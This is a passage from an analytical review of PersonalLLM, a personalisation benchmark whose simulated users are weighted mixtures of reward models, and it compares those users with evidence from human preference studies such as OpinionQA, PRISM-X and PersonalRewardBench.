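The last row is a realistic upper limit, since even two samples of the same people differ slightly. PersonalLLM's users get about a twentieth of the way from equal shares to that limit, and the trained model gets more than halfway. The comparison is a little unfair to the users, because a single population cannot match Democrats and Republicans at once. Besides improving the average, training helped capture differences between groups. When Suh and colleagues named different education groups, a smaller trained model's answers shifted much as the real groups' answers differ, while the untrained version's did not.

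*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with the baseline by building the baseline into its score. A model scores 0 if it does only as well as equal shares, and 100 if it matches people perfectly. The benchmark combines OpinionQA with 19 other datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and surveys from many countries. The best of 45 language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which means those ten matched people less closely than equal shares would have.

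Scores have improved since 2023 partly because researchers changed how they ask. Hu and colleagues had chatbots state the percentage of people who would choose each option, which worked much better than Santurkar and colleagues' method of reading off the probability the model gave each answer. The newest models tested are from early 2025, and scores rose steadily with model size, so today's models may well do better. Beating the models of 2023 is no longer a demanding standard, but nobody has established where PersonalLLM's users would fall on this scale.

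### What a survey cannot test

Even a high score on OpinionQA would not show whether PersonalLLM's simulated users choose between long chatbot responses as real people do. Those responses differ in tone, detail and formatting as well as content, while the survey's options are often only a few words long. If a reward model scores "very worried" above "not too worried", the score may reflect the wording, or what a helpful assistant would be expected to write. Neither would show which travel advice users based on that model prefer. Zollo and colleagues consider OpinionQA appropriate because it covers a broad range of topics, as their prompts do. But Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to open-ended text. They also describe their dataset as a way to probe models, and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise.

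The score also measures only aggregate fidelity, not agreement with particular people. Because it treats every question separately, a simulated population can score well even if its users hold implausible combinations of opinions. Suppose half the public wants stricter gun laws, half considers climate change urgent, and 40% holds both views. A simulated population with the same split on each question would score a perfect 1 on both, even if it combined the views at random so that only 25% of its users held both.

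Language models fail this kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had them complete whole census questionnaires, showing each model its earlier answers before each new question. They then trained a classifier to tell these questionnaires from real ones, and it was right more than 90% of the time for every model. Reward-model users could do better or worse. Most of PersonalLLM's users follow one base model closely, so their answers should be stable, but no one has checked whether real people hold the same combinations of views. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their individual personas for bias or for agreement with any part of the population.

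A model can also choose each answer about as often as people do but arrive at its answers differently. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) examines whether changes to a question affect language models as they affect people. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had almost the same representativeness score, but their answers shifted very differently when the questions changed.

### Does the ImageNet analogy hold?

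Zollo and colleagues defend their benchmark mainly through the comparison with ImageNet, the image collection, and do not rely on the survey. They call human evaluation the gold standard, say that their users have limited realism, and describe the benchmark as a reasonable first step.

A test doesn't have to resemble its eventual application, so the analogy holds in that respect. A program that can tell dog breeds apart has learned to use fine visual detail, which is useful for other tasks. Similarly, a method that quickly identifies the mixture of reward models it is tested on might be good at working out what a person likes.

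However, ImageNet's photographs showed real objects and people labelled them, so a program that scored higher on ImageNet agreed more often with human judgements about the world. In PersonalLLM, reward models supply both the labels that a method learns from and the scores that evaluate it. People influenced those models through their training data, but no person chose between the eight responses. A method could therefore improve its score by exploiting a quirk of the ten base models, such as a tendency to score a certain opening phrase highly, and the benchmark would count this as better personalisation.

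Labelling errors also matter differently in the two cases. If someone labels a beagle as a foxhound, the dog is still a beagle, and other people's labels can reveal the mistake. A preference has no correct answer apart from what the person would choose. A simulated user has no real person behind it, so collecting more labels from the same reward models would only repeat those models' preferences.

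Zollo and colleagues also point to a closer precedent, the simulated users that researchers have long used to develop recommender systems. This shows that the practice is common and convenient, but it supports the benchmark only to the extent that methods that did well with those simulated users also did well with real ones.

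## Do simulated users disagree with one another as people do?

A benchmark for personalisation needs users who want different things. PersonalLLM's simulated users disagree with one another much more than the persona-prompted users that Zollo and colleagues compared them with. But that test involved no people, and the few available comparisons with human raters suggest that simulated users' disagreements follow different patterns from people's.

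### How varied the choices are

Zollo and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 users and recorded each user's highest-scoring response among the eight available for each of 1,000 test prompts. The most popular response won a majority on only about half of the prompts, and at least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite on roughly 60%. When they instead prompted a single reward model with 500 written personas, one response won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts, and five or more were some user's favourite on only about 30%. The persona-prompted users also strongly favoured four of the eight chatbots, while PersonalLLM's users spread their choices more evenly.

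As one would expect, the simulated users also disagreed more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where".

The comparison slightly favors PersonalLLM, because a response counts if even one user supports it and PersonalLLM had twice as many users. The choice of baseline matters more. The baseline gave personas to a reward model, which developers train to judge how good a response is, not to imagine how someone else would judge it. A conversational language model might make better use of the same personas, so the result is weak evidence about persona prompting in general.

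Neither statistic has a known human value to aim for. If 1,000 users picked responses at random, practically no response would win a majority, and all eight would have supporters on every prompt. Random users would therefore do better than PersonalLLM's users on both statistics. But PersonalLLM's users are far from random. Most follow one base model closely, so a majority usually means that about six of the ten base models chose the same response. Ten models picking at random would agree to that extent on fewer than 1% of prompts.

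### Why more disagreement is not closer agreement with people

A faithful population would split where people split, in the same proportions and in the same direction. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this idea into a measure. For each pair of responses, they compare the share of people who prefer one response, p*, with the weighted share of reward models that do:

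$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big], \qquad \text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big]$$

Here α_j is the weight on reward model j, and the bold 1 equals 1 if that model prefers y and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer Naples to the Colosseum. Four simulated populations would score as follows:

| Simulated users who choose Naples | Disagreement compared with people | Squared error |
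|---|---|---|
| 70% | Same | 0 |
| 50% | More | 0.04 |
| 100% | None | 0.09 |
| 30% | Same | 0.16 |

The population in the last row disagrees exactly as much as the real people do, yet it is further from them than a unanimous population is.

Reward models fitted to human votes can do well on this measure. Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight models in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and adjusted the mixture's weights after each addition. On new prompts, mixtures of only two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always gives a definite answer could achieve. PersonalLLM draws its weights at random instead, so its users' splits are not fitted to human ones. Even a well-fitted mixture would not show what each person prefers, because many different sets of individuals can produce the same vote shares.

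The same paper reports the average majority size in four datasets. The last column below adds the average expected if the same number of judges flipped coins.

| Dataset | Judges | Judges per pair | Average majority | Majority from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 69–75% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 62% |
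| TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | 64–66% |

PersonalLLM's judges agree with one another more than HelpSteer2's do, although PersonalLLM's 76% is close to HelpSteer2's 74% and looks typical of the human datasets. Small panels often produce lopsided votes by chance, and HelpSteer2's figure is within the range for coin flips. PersonalLLM's figure comes from ten judges and is well above what coin flips would produce in a panel that size. MultiPref's 63% is lower than four independent votes could average, so it probably reflects how the researchers handled ties.

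### Eight reward models and five people

Dong and colleagues compared PersonalLLM in more detail with TL;DR, a collection of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. Each of their eight simulated users was a single reward model rather than a weighted mixture of models. The human raters were the five people who had judged the most summaries.

| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 8 reward models | 5 people |
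| Pairs with any disagreement | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | 16% | 27% |
| Judges' agreement with the majority | 33–93% | 81–87% |

The reward models disagreed on more pairs than the people did, but usually only one or two of the eight models differed from the rest. The people were unanimous on about half the pairs, and when they disagreed, they split three to two more often than four to one.

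Part of the difference comes from the number of judges, since eight are more likely than five to include a dissenter. If each reward model dissented independently at the same rate, using five of them would lower the 87% to about 72%. The tasks also differ, because open questions about travel or politics leave more room for taste than a summary, which has a fairly clear purpose. Five people judging PersonalLLM's responses might therefore disagree far more than these five did about summaries.

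### The user who agrees with the majority a third of the time

One reward model, which Dong and colleagues call User 8, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A user with unrelated taste would agree about half the time, so this model tends to prefer what most of the others reject. It accounts for much of the 87% because it disagrees with the majority on about two-thirds of all pairs. The published figures imply that the other seven models agree with the majority between 80% and 93% of the time on average, which is similar to the rate for human raters.

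Dong and colleagues do not identify User 8. An obvious candidate is the Beaver cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, if nobody reversed its sign. Reversing User 8's scores would raise its agreement with the majority from 33% to roughly 67%, which is still low but much less strange. The disagreement could also reflect a real difference in taste, such as a preference for brevity in a group that likes detail.

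They also found that training reward models on individual PersonalLLM users made the models worse at the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench. The cost model could explain this if it led a user to favour risky answers. But the result doesn't show that it did, because training on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose users differ in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, caused a similar decline.

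The answer affects what the benchmark can show about minorities. Dong and colleagues treat User 8 as a minority user whose views personalisation should protect. They find that a global reward model fails for this user, while a model trained only on the user's own choices succeeds. But if User 8 is a cost model with the wrong sign, that success, like the result for the minority in Zhao and colleagues' test, is weak evidence that personalisation protects people with unusual views.

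### Taste, pretraining and chance

Reward models can disagree because different people labelled their training data, or because their developers gave the raters different instructions. A simulation of how people differ needs this kind of disagreement. But reward models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the raters.

One source of disagreement between simulated users is the language model that a developer starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. The original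 language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

More preference data narrowed the gap. With about 77,000 pairs, it shrank during the first third of training and then held steady. The researchers needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it, and using a different preference dataset made little difference. Reward models that another team had trained with a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. PersonalLLM's base models start from several families of language model, so some of its users may differ because of pretraining text rather than the raters' preferences. Such differences could still resemble real ones between people, since people wrote most of that text.

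Simulated users can also disagree by chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs with the same settings. The ten gave noticeably different scores even to a plain factual answer about who created Superman. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point gap between two responses raises the preference for the higher-scoring one from 50% to 88%.

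The ten layers shared one frozen language model, so fully separate training runs might differ more. A simulated user's choice depends only on which response scores higher, but the researchers do not report how often the ten layers disagreed about that. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses did vary substantially from layer to layer, so the layers were not simply adding different constants to the same scores.

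Banerjee and colleagues interpret this disagreement as uncertainty. Their training method makes a chatbot more cautious about responses on which the reward models disagree, much as earlier work used groups of reward models to guard against any one model's mistakes. Zollo and colleagues interpret the disagreement as variety in taste. Both interpretations can be partly right, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the disagreement is taste. Banerjee and colleagues use FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 as the "true" reward in one experiment, while PersonalLLM treats the same model as one of ten possible tastes.

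### Mistakes that reward models share

Reward models can also agree when people would not. Suppose half of all travellers prefer the Colosseum answer, but every base model scores the Naples answer higher because it opens by complimenting the question. Every PersonalLLM user would then choose Naples, and measuring how much the models disagree would not reveal the error, because they all make it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging several evaluators can suppress their separate errors, but all of them may still respond to the same spurious feature.

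Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, provide evidence that such shared departures from human judgement are large. They had ten reward models, none of them among PersonalLLM's ten, rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts by greatness. They compared the results with a ranking from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons of the same items. Kendall's τ averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. It averaged only 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs.

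If the models departed from the human ranking independently, two models would correlate at only about 0.12 (assuming normally distributed scores). The observed correlation is much higher, which means that the models share preferences that the website's visitors do not. For example, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. The size of the effect could be quite different in PersonalLLM, because the visitors were volunteers who also saw pictures, and ranking concepts is very different from choosing between chatbot responses.

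In another test, the same ten models scored every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Models that ranked closer together on the RewardBench leaderboard ordered these answers more similarly. Leaderboard position and a shared underlying language model together explained 80% of the variation in how similar two reward models were. This makes it more likely that choosing base models by their RewardBench results limited the variety of PersonalLLM's users.

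Research on ordinary language models suggests that newer base models might not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If reward models follow the same trend, replacing PersonalLLM's 2024 models with today's better ones could make each simulated user's judgements more sensible but the users as a group less varied.

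### People also disagree with themselves

A simulated user always makes the same choice between the same two responses, while a person may choose differently on another day. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, a guess based on what psychologists consider good reliability in a questionnaire. They give the figure for TL;DR's raters as unknown.

Without repeated judgements, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement in TL;DR comes from differences in taste. Five people with the same taste could have produced nearly all of it. Suppose they each chose at random on the same 40% of pairs, and departed from their shared taste 4% of the time on the rest. They would disagree on 49% of pairs and split three to two on 26%, and each rater would agree with the majority about 85% of the time. All three figures are very close to the real ones. The reward models'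 disagreements are all stable, so a personalised model could in principle learn every one of them.

Leaving out this noise makes a benchmark easier, as the example of the five travellers showed. In general, if the majority's answer suits a share m of users, and each user follows their own taste with probability c, the advantage of perfect personalisation is

$$(1-m)(2c-1)$$

In this table, m is 80%. The last column shows how many comparisons a method needs to tell two types of user apart with at least 95% reliability, counting only pairs on which the two types have opposite tastes.

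| User follows own taste | Same choice when asked twice | Advantage of perfect personalisation | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 points | 1 |
| 90% | 82% | 16 points | 3 |
| 80% | 68% | 12 points | 7 |
| 70% | 58% | 8 points | 15 |

Noise therefore also increases the number of past choices that personalisation needs. A method that works after five simulated choices might need dozens of real ones. A noiseless benchmark also doesn't measure how well a method handles contradictory evidence.

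PersonalLLM's design probably widens this gap between simulated and real users. Dong and colleagues note that people may be less consistent when two outputs differ only slightly, and Zollo and colleagues deliberately collected responses of similar quality. An experimenter could easily add noise by drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always taking the higher score, but the amount of noise would depend on the scale of the base models' scores. Setting it realistically would require showing people the same pairs twice and counting how often they change their minds.

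## How well do simulators predict one person's choices?

The most direct test of a reward-model user would fit the weights of several existing reward models to a real person's choices and then predict that person's other choices. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence is indirect and comes from language models told to play particular people and from single reward models that are given no information about who is judging. Both usually predict individual choices better than guessing, but sometimes no better than a rule that predicts the same answer for everyone.

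### The missing experiment

Several studies include part of this test. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* learns a set of base reward functions, then fits a weight for each one to a new user's answers. But GPT-4o plays the real PRISM participants, so the weights describe GPT-4o's choices. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) adjusts the weights of an ensemble of extra output layers on a single reward model, using only one to five labelled examples. Those examples represent a new type of data, which may come from more than one person.

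*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a single reward model's scores to real individuals. It gives each PRISM participant an offset and a slope, which convert the model's score into a prediction of that person's rating. If someone has given few ratings, the method pulls their offset and slope towards the average participant's. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58% compared with using the same slope for everyone. The adjustment accounts for how generously or harshly each person rates, but as long as their slope is positive, it doesn't change which response they are predicted to choose.

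An experiment by Barreto and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that weights alone would be enough. They trained a reward model on pooled choices, kept its internal features fixed, and fitted only its final layer to each new user. This predicted the user's choices no better than the pooled model did. Features learned from choices tagged by person worked much better, with about 70% accuracy after ten examples. However, the users in this experiment were artificial. PersonalLLM's base models also come from pooled data, but ten separately trained reward models may differ in more useful ways than the features inside one.

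PRISM could support the missing experiment. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset that combines persistent user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several candidate responses. A researcher could score PRISM's responses with PersonalLLM's ten base models, fit ten weights to some of each participant's choices, and test them on the rest. *Drift* (2025) notes that PRISM has at most 50 instances per user, too few to train a trustworthy reward model of one person. But fitting ten weights takes much less data, and the average accuracy over hundreds of participants would be fairly precise even if the estimate for each person was imprecise.

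### How predictable people are

Researchers can estimate the self-consistency ceiling, the limit that people's own inconsistency sets for any simulator, by asking the same questions twice. Suppose a person has a stable taste but gives the opposite answer with probability e each time. Two of their answers match if both follow the taste or both depart from it:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = 1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

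Here a is the share of repeated questions on which the person's two answers match. If a is 80%, then e is about 11%, so a simulator that always predicts the person's true taste is right about 89% of the time. This is higher than 80% because the simulator's prediction has no noise and is compared with one noisy answer, whereas a is measured by comparing two noisy answers.

The ceiling is lower if the noise is concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose a traveller is certain about 60 pairs out of 100 and flips a coin on the other 40. She will again give matching answers 80% of the time, but now no simulator can be right on more than 80 of the 100 on average. An 80% match therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%. Both limits assume that her second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers what she chose last time, she will look more consistent than she is.

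In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, which implies a ceiling between 68% and 80% on how accurately a simulator could predict their choices. The repeat rate was 73.9% for preferences that had been strong the first time and 58.6% for slight ones. With so few people, the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more.

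In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues set the ceiling for predicting a person's favourite chatbot at 68.8%, the rate at which people's ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite. This ceiling doesn't account for changes of mind from one day to the next, but it does include disagreements between the two ways of asking. As with repeated choices, both answers are noisy, so a perfect simulator could exceed 68.8%. For example, if people name their true favourite with a fixed probability and otherwise pick evenly among the other three, a simulator that always knew the true favourite would match their answer about 82% of the time.

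### 530 people and their twins

The original PRISM study took place in 2023, with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant answered questions about their background and values and described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. They then wrote prompts and rated responses from up to four chatbots on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Each conversation continued with the chatbot they had rated highest, and at every later turn they rated two more of its responses. The researchers used 21 chatbots and told them to answer in under 50 words, partly so that length would not determine the ratings. The British and American samples, 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

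In 2025, 530 of these participants, from 52 countries, returned for PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues had them compare four chatbots based on Meta's Llama. The first was the ordinary version, the second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, the third was trained to adapt to each participant, and the fourth received a written description of the participant.

Each person completed four trials: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they sent the same opening prompt to all four chatbots, chose their favourite response, talked to the chatbots side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. The chatbots appeared in random positions on the screen, under labels such as "Model A" that hid their identities.

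GPT-4o also played a twin of each participant, working from a description of that person. In one version of the experiment, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same theme before ranking the chatbots. The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

The twins' close match on averages is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only four chatbots, two of which people clearly preferred. Kirk and colleagues measured the match with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer lists. The model gives each chatbot a number called its worth, and a chatbot's chance of coming first is its worth divided by the sum of all four. The correlation with the human worths was 0.99 for the twins that read the participants' conversations and 0.98 for those that held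 their own conversations, but the twins that read the participants' conversations put the top two chatbots in the wrong order.

Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with individuals. Four chatbots form six pairs. For each trial, τ is the number of pairs that the twin and the person put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

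| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Twin, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The overall human ranking, given to everyone (estimate) | 0.22 | 61% | 33% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The estimate in the fourth row is calculated from the published odds. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the individually trained one was about 1.7 times as likely to come first, the one trained on everyone's ratings 1.6 times, and the one with the written description 0.8 times. The most popular chatbot therefore came first in about a third of the human rankings. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, predicting the same overall order for everyone would give a τ of about 0.22.

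A program that ignored both the person and the conversation would therefore have done about as well as the twins on most of these measures. Only the twins that read the conversations identified favourites noticeably more often than such a program would. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because the program would need the chatbots' identities, which the twins did not have. A fairer baseline might be a simulated population that matches the human averages perfectly but assigns its rankings to people at random. This baseline would name the right favourite about 27% of the time. Against it, even the twins that held their own conversations provided some information, but not much.

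The twins that read the conversations also had an advantage that simulators normally lack, because they could see how the participant had replied to each chatbot. These replies contain some information about the person's preferences. The chatbot that a participant talked to first, or wrote the most to, was their stated favourite in roughly 30% to 39% of cases.

### Why the twins missed

Part of the problem was that the twins tended to favour the first chatbot they saw. Because the order was random, the chatbot in each position should have been ranked best in 25% of trials. Among the people, the share ranged from 23.2% to 28.6% across positions. The twins that read the conversations ranked the first chatbot best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. For the twins that held their own conversations, the shares were 44.9% and 7.2%.

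Position bias helps explain how the twins could match averages but miss individuals. Over many trials, each chatbot appears in each position about equally often, so the bias cancels out, but in any one trial it can easily determine the answer. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have a position bias, and neither can a reward-model user built from such models. The twins also shared some general tastes with people, such as a preference for longer responses, which would have helped them match averages more than individual choices.

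Differences in subject matter explain less. When the twins chose what to discuss, they favoured familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while people raised subjects such as abortion and immigration to the United Kingdom. But the results were similar when Kirk and colleagues gave the twins each participant's real opening prompt.

The descriptions were two years old, but this probably did little harm. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

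A more likely explanation is that the descriptions contain little information about the choices people go on to make. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer a description of each PRISM participant from that person's choices. A second model then judged whether this description strongly matched what the participant had written about their own preferences. With the largest model they used, it found a match 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% when the description was paired with a randomly selected participant's statement. Many of the statements may be too general to distinguish one person from another.

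Demographics seem to add even less. When Ryan and colleagues gave them to three Llama models acting as judges, accuracy on PRISM changed by −0.5 to +3.3 percentage points. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 comparisons that people made after talking to pairs of anonymous chatbots, concludes that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge.

Kirk and colleagues call their simulator "relatively naive" and say it does not show the limit of what better methods could achieve. It uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and other researchers have since trained simulators directly on people's behaviour. A simulator that used a newer model, had the person's past choices and saw the options in several orders might do considerably better.

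### Reward models and real choices

Reward models have no persona, so researchers test them differently, by counting how often a model gives the higher score to the response that a real person preferred. Nearly all of these tests use a global reward model, so the results show how well one base model can do before any mixing or fitting.

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to test how well models predict individual people's choices. It uses the choices of 854 people, 131 from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. They kept people with at least five preference pairs, used a language model to select prompts on which tastes might differ, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. The typical participant from Chatbot Arena has 7 pairs, and the typical participant from PRISM has 22.

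Global reward models trained on other choices from the same two sources predicted 68% to 71% of the Arena choices and 62% to 64% of the PRISM choices. Llama models that judged the pairs directly, with no information about the person, predicted 54% to 57% of the Arena choices and 52% to 54% of the PRISM choices. The way the pairs were selected biases this comparison against the Llama judges. If five judges split three to two on a pair, either 60% or 40% of them are right, so similar judges can hardly do much better than chance. The reward models did not have the same disadvantage, and they had also been trained on thousands of choices by the same kinds of users.

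Information about the individual barely helped the reward models. In the best case, adding the inferred descriptions raised accuracy on Arena from 71.5% to 72.2%, with a margin of error of about five points. The existing personalised reward models that Ryan and colleagues tested did worse than the global one.

Other studies found similar accuracy. For *PEBS*, Raj trained a global reward model on PRISM and tested it on 278 people whose choices were not in its training data. It predicted the preferred response in 64.0% of 5,402 pairs. Prolific reports that accuracy in predicting preferences in its own data levels off at 66%. *DualEval* (2026) tested two existing reward models on 891 comparisons from a chatbot arena in which human judges had picked a clear winner. Accuracy varied by subject and was highest in mathematics for both models.

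| People's choices | Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, contested pairs | Trained on Arena | 68–71% |
| PRISM, contested pairs | Trained on PRISM | 62–64% |
| PRISM, new participants | Trained on PRISM | 64% |
| Arena comparisons with a clear winner | Public | 57–71% |
| Arena comparisons with a clear winner | Proprietary | 72–88% |

PersonalLLM's base models are most like the public model in the fourth row, since they are openly available and their developers did not train them for these users. Across all 891 pairs, the public model was right about 62% of the time and the proprietary one about 75%, so better reward models exist, at least for predicting what people in general prefer.

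A score of 64% is hard to judge without knowing the highest score possible. Suppose people follow their own taste 80% of the time, as the retest of ChatGPT users would allow, and 75% of them share the majority's taste on a typical pair. A global reward model that always predicted the majority's taste would be right about 80% of the majority's choices and 20% of everyone else's, or 65% overall. A score of 64% could therefore come from a nearly perfect global model of people who are inconsistent and divided, in which case only personalisation could improve it, up to a limit of 80%. It could also come from a mediocre model of people who are consistent and mostly agree, in which case a better global model would be enough to improve it.

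### When someone else judges for the user

Some tests of personalisation replace the user's own choice with a rule about what the user should want. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) began with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of points that the answer should cover for that person. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write one response that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. A model is counted as right if it picks the response that covers the points, although the users never chose between the two.

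Gemini 3 Flash itself achieved the highest accuracy, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle. Reward models that output a single score ranged from 48.5% to 75.0% across the three subject areas. In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so these figures do not measure how well the models understood individuals. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models beat chance because a person's requirements partly overlap with what everyone wants from a good answer.

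The pairs also differ somewhat in general quality. Human annotators scored the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. A reward model could use that difference to choose between responses without knowing the user's taste. When Ma and colleagues gave reward models the user's past questions, accuracy fell, probably because developers do not train such models to use this kind of information. When the models received the list of points itself, they were almost always right. This suggests that working out what a person wants is harder than judging whether a response provides it.

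Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used human judges in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, but the judges were not the users either. They extracted facts about real users from those users' chatbot conversations and had three annotators decide which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then each wrote a personalised response and a generic one. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be either as good as or worse than the generic ones.

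Language-model judges gave the personalised responses higher ratings than the annotators did, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, at about 0.37 for the best judge. Several openly available models favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators hardly cared about such mentions. The models had also rated 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, compared with about 20% for each annotator. A simulator with these biases would overstate the value of personalisation even if it had a perfect description of the user's background.

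Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325, but that is the wrong comparison if the models' target was the average of the three annotators, which is less noisy than any one of them. In that case, a fourth annotator of the same kind would correlate with the target at about 0.44, and the reward models would be clearly worse than another person. Neither 0.325 nor 0.44 measures how well anyone can predict the actual user, who might have welcomed a reference to machine learning that an annotator found pointless.

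Existing simulators still perform poorly when users judge for themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) examines tools that write personalised research reports. No language-model judge in the study predicted users' satisfaction significantly better than always guessing the most common answer.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of responses to their own questions, in which one response used facts about them and the other did not. The analysis covers 291 pairs on which the participant had a strong preference. Always choosing the response without personal facts would have matched the participant's choice in 55.0% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it in 58.1%. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model matched it in 58.8% when it saw only the question and the responses, and in 52.9% when it also saw the facts about the participant. With those facts, it chose the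 personalised response in 81.1% of pairs, while the participants chose it in 45.0%.

The same study predicted choices much better with a weighted sum. The researchers used a language model and simple counts to measure twelve differences between the two responses, such as their number of headings and whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the user. They fitted a weight for each difference to some participants' choices, then tested the weights on other participants. Accuracy rose to 72.8%, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. But by the reasoning above, the ceiling on accuracy could be anywhere from 73.9% to about 85%, so there may be considerable room for improvement.

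This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to fitting a reward-model user to real choices, although the twelve measurements are not reward models and every participant has the same weights. Because the weights are shared, the gain came from learning what the participants had in common. A simulated user with individual weights would have to improve on that gain.

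## Do reward models share people's preferences for length and formatting?

Reward models share some of people's preferences for length and formatting. In a controlled test, they chose the more structured version of an answer about as often as people did. But they also tended to choose a version that a language model had simply made longer, which people usually rejected. PersonalLLM's test of length and formatting involved no people, so it can show that the simulated users' preferences vary, but not that they vary in the same way as people's.

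### PersonalLLM's feature test

Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, with α at 0.05, and collected each user's most and least preferred responses to every test prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression for each user, which estimates the probability that a response is one of the favourites from measurements of its text:

$$P(\text{favourite}) = \sigma\Big(c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{7} c_k f_k(y)\Big)$$

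The seven measurements f_k are the average word length and the numbers of tokens, different words, very common words such as "the", punctuation marks, list items, and adjectives and adverbs combined. A positive coefficient c_k means that the user's favourites tend to have a higher f_k when the other six measurements are equal.

The coefficients for length and list items differed between users and were not consistently positive or negative. Zollo and colleagues call this encouraging because it suggests that the users do not all follow a simple rule, such as preferring the longest response. But the users' preferences could vary as much as people's do and still differ from people's on average.

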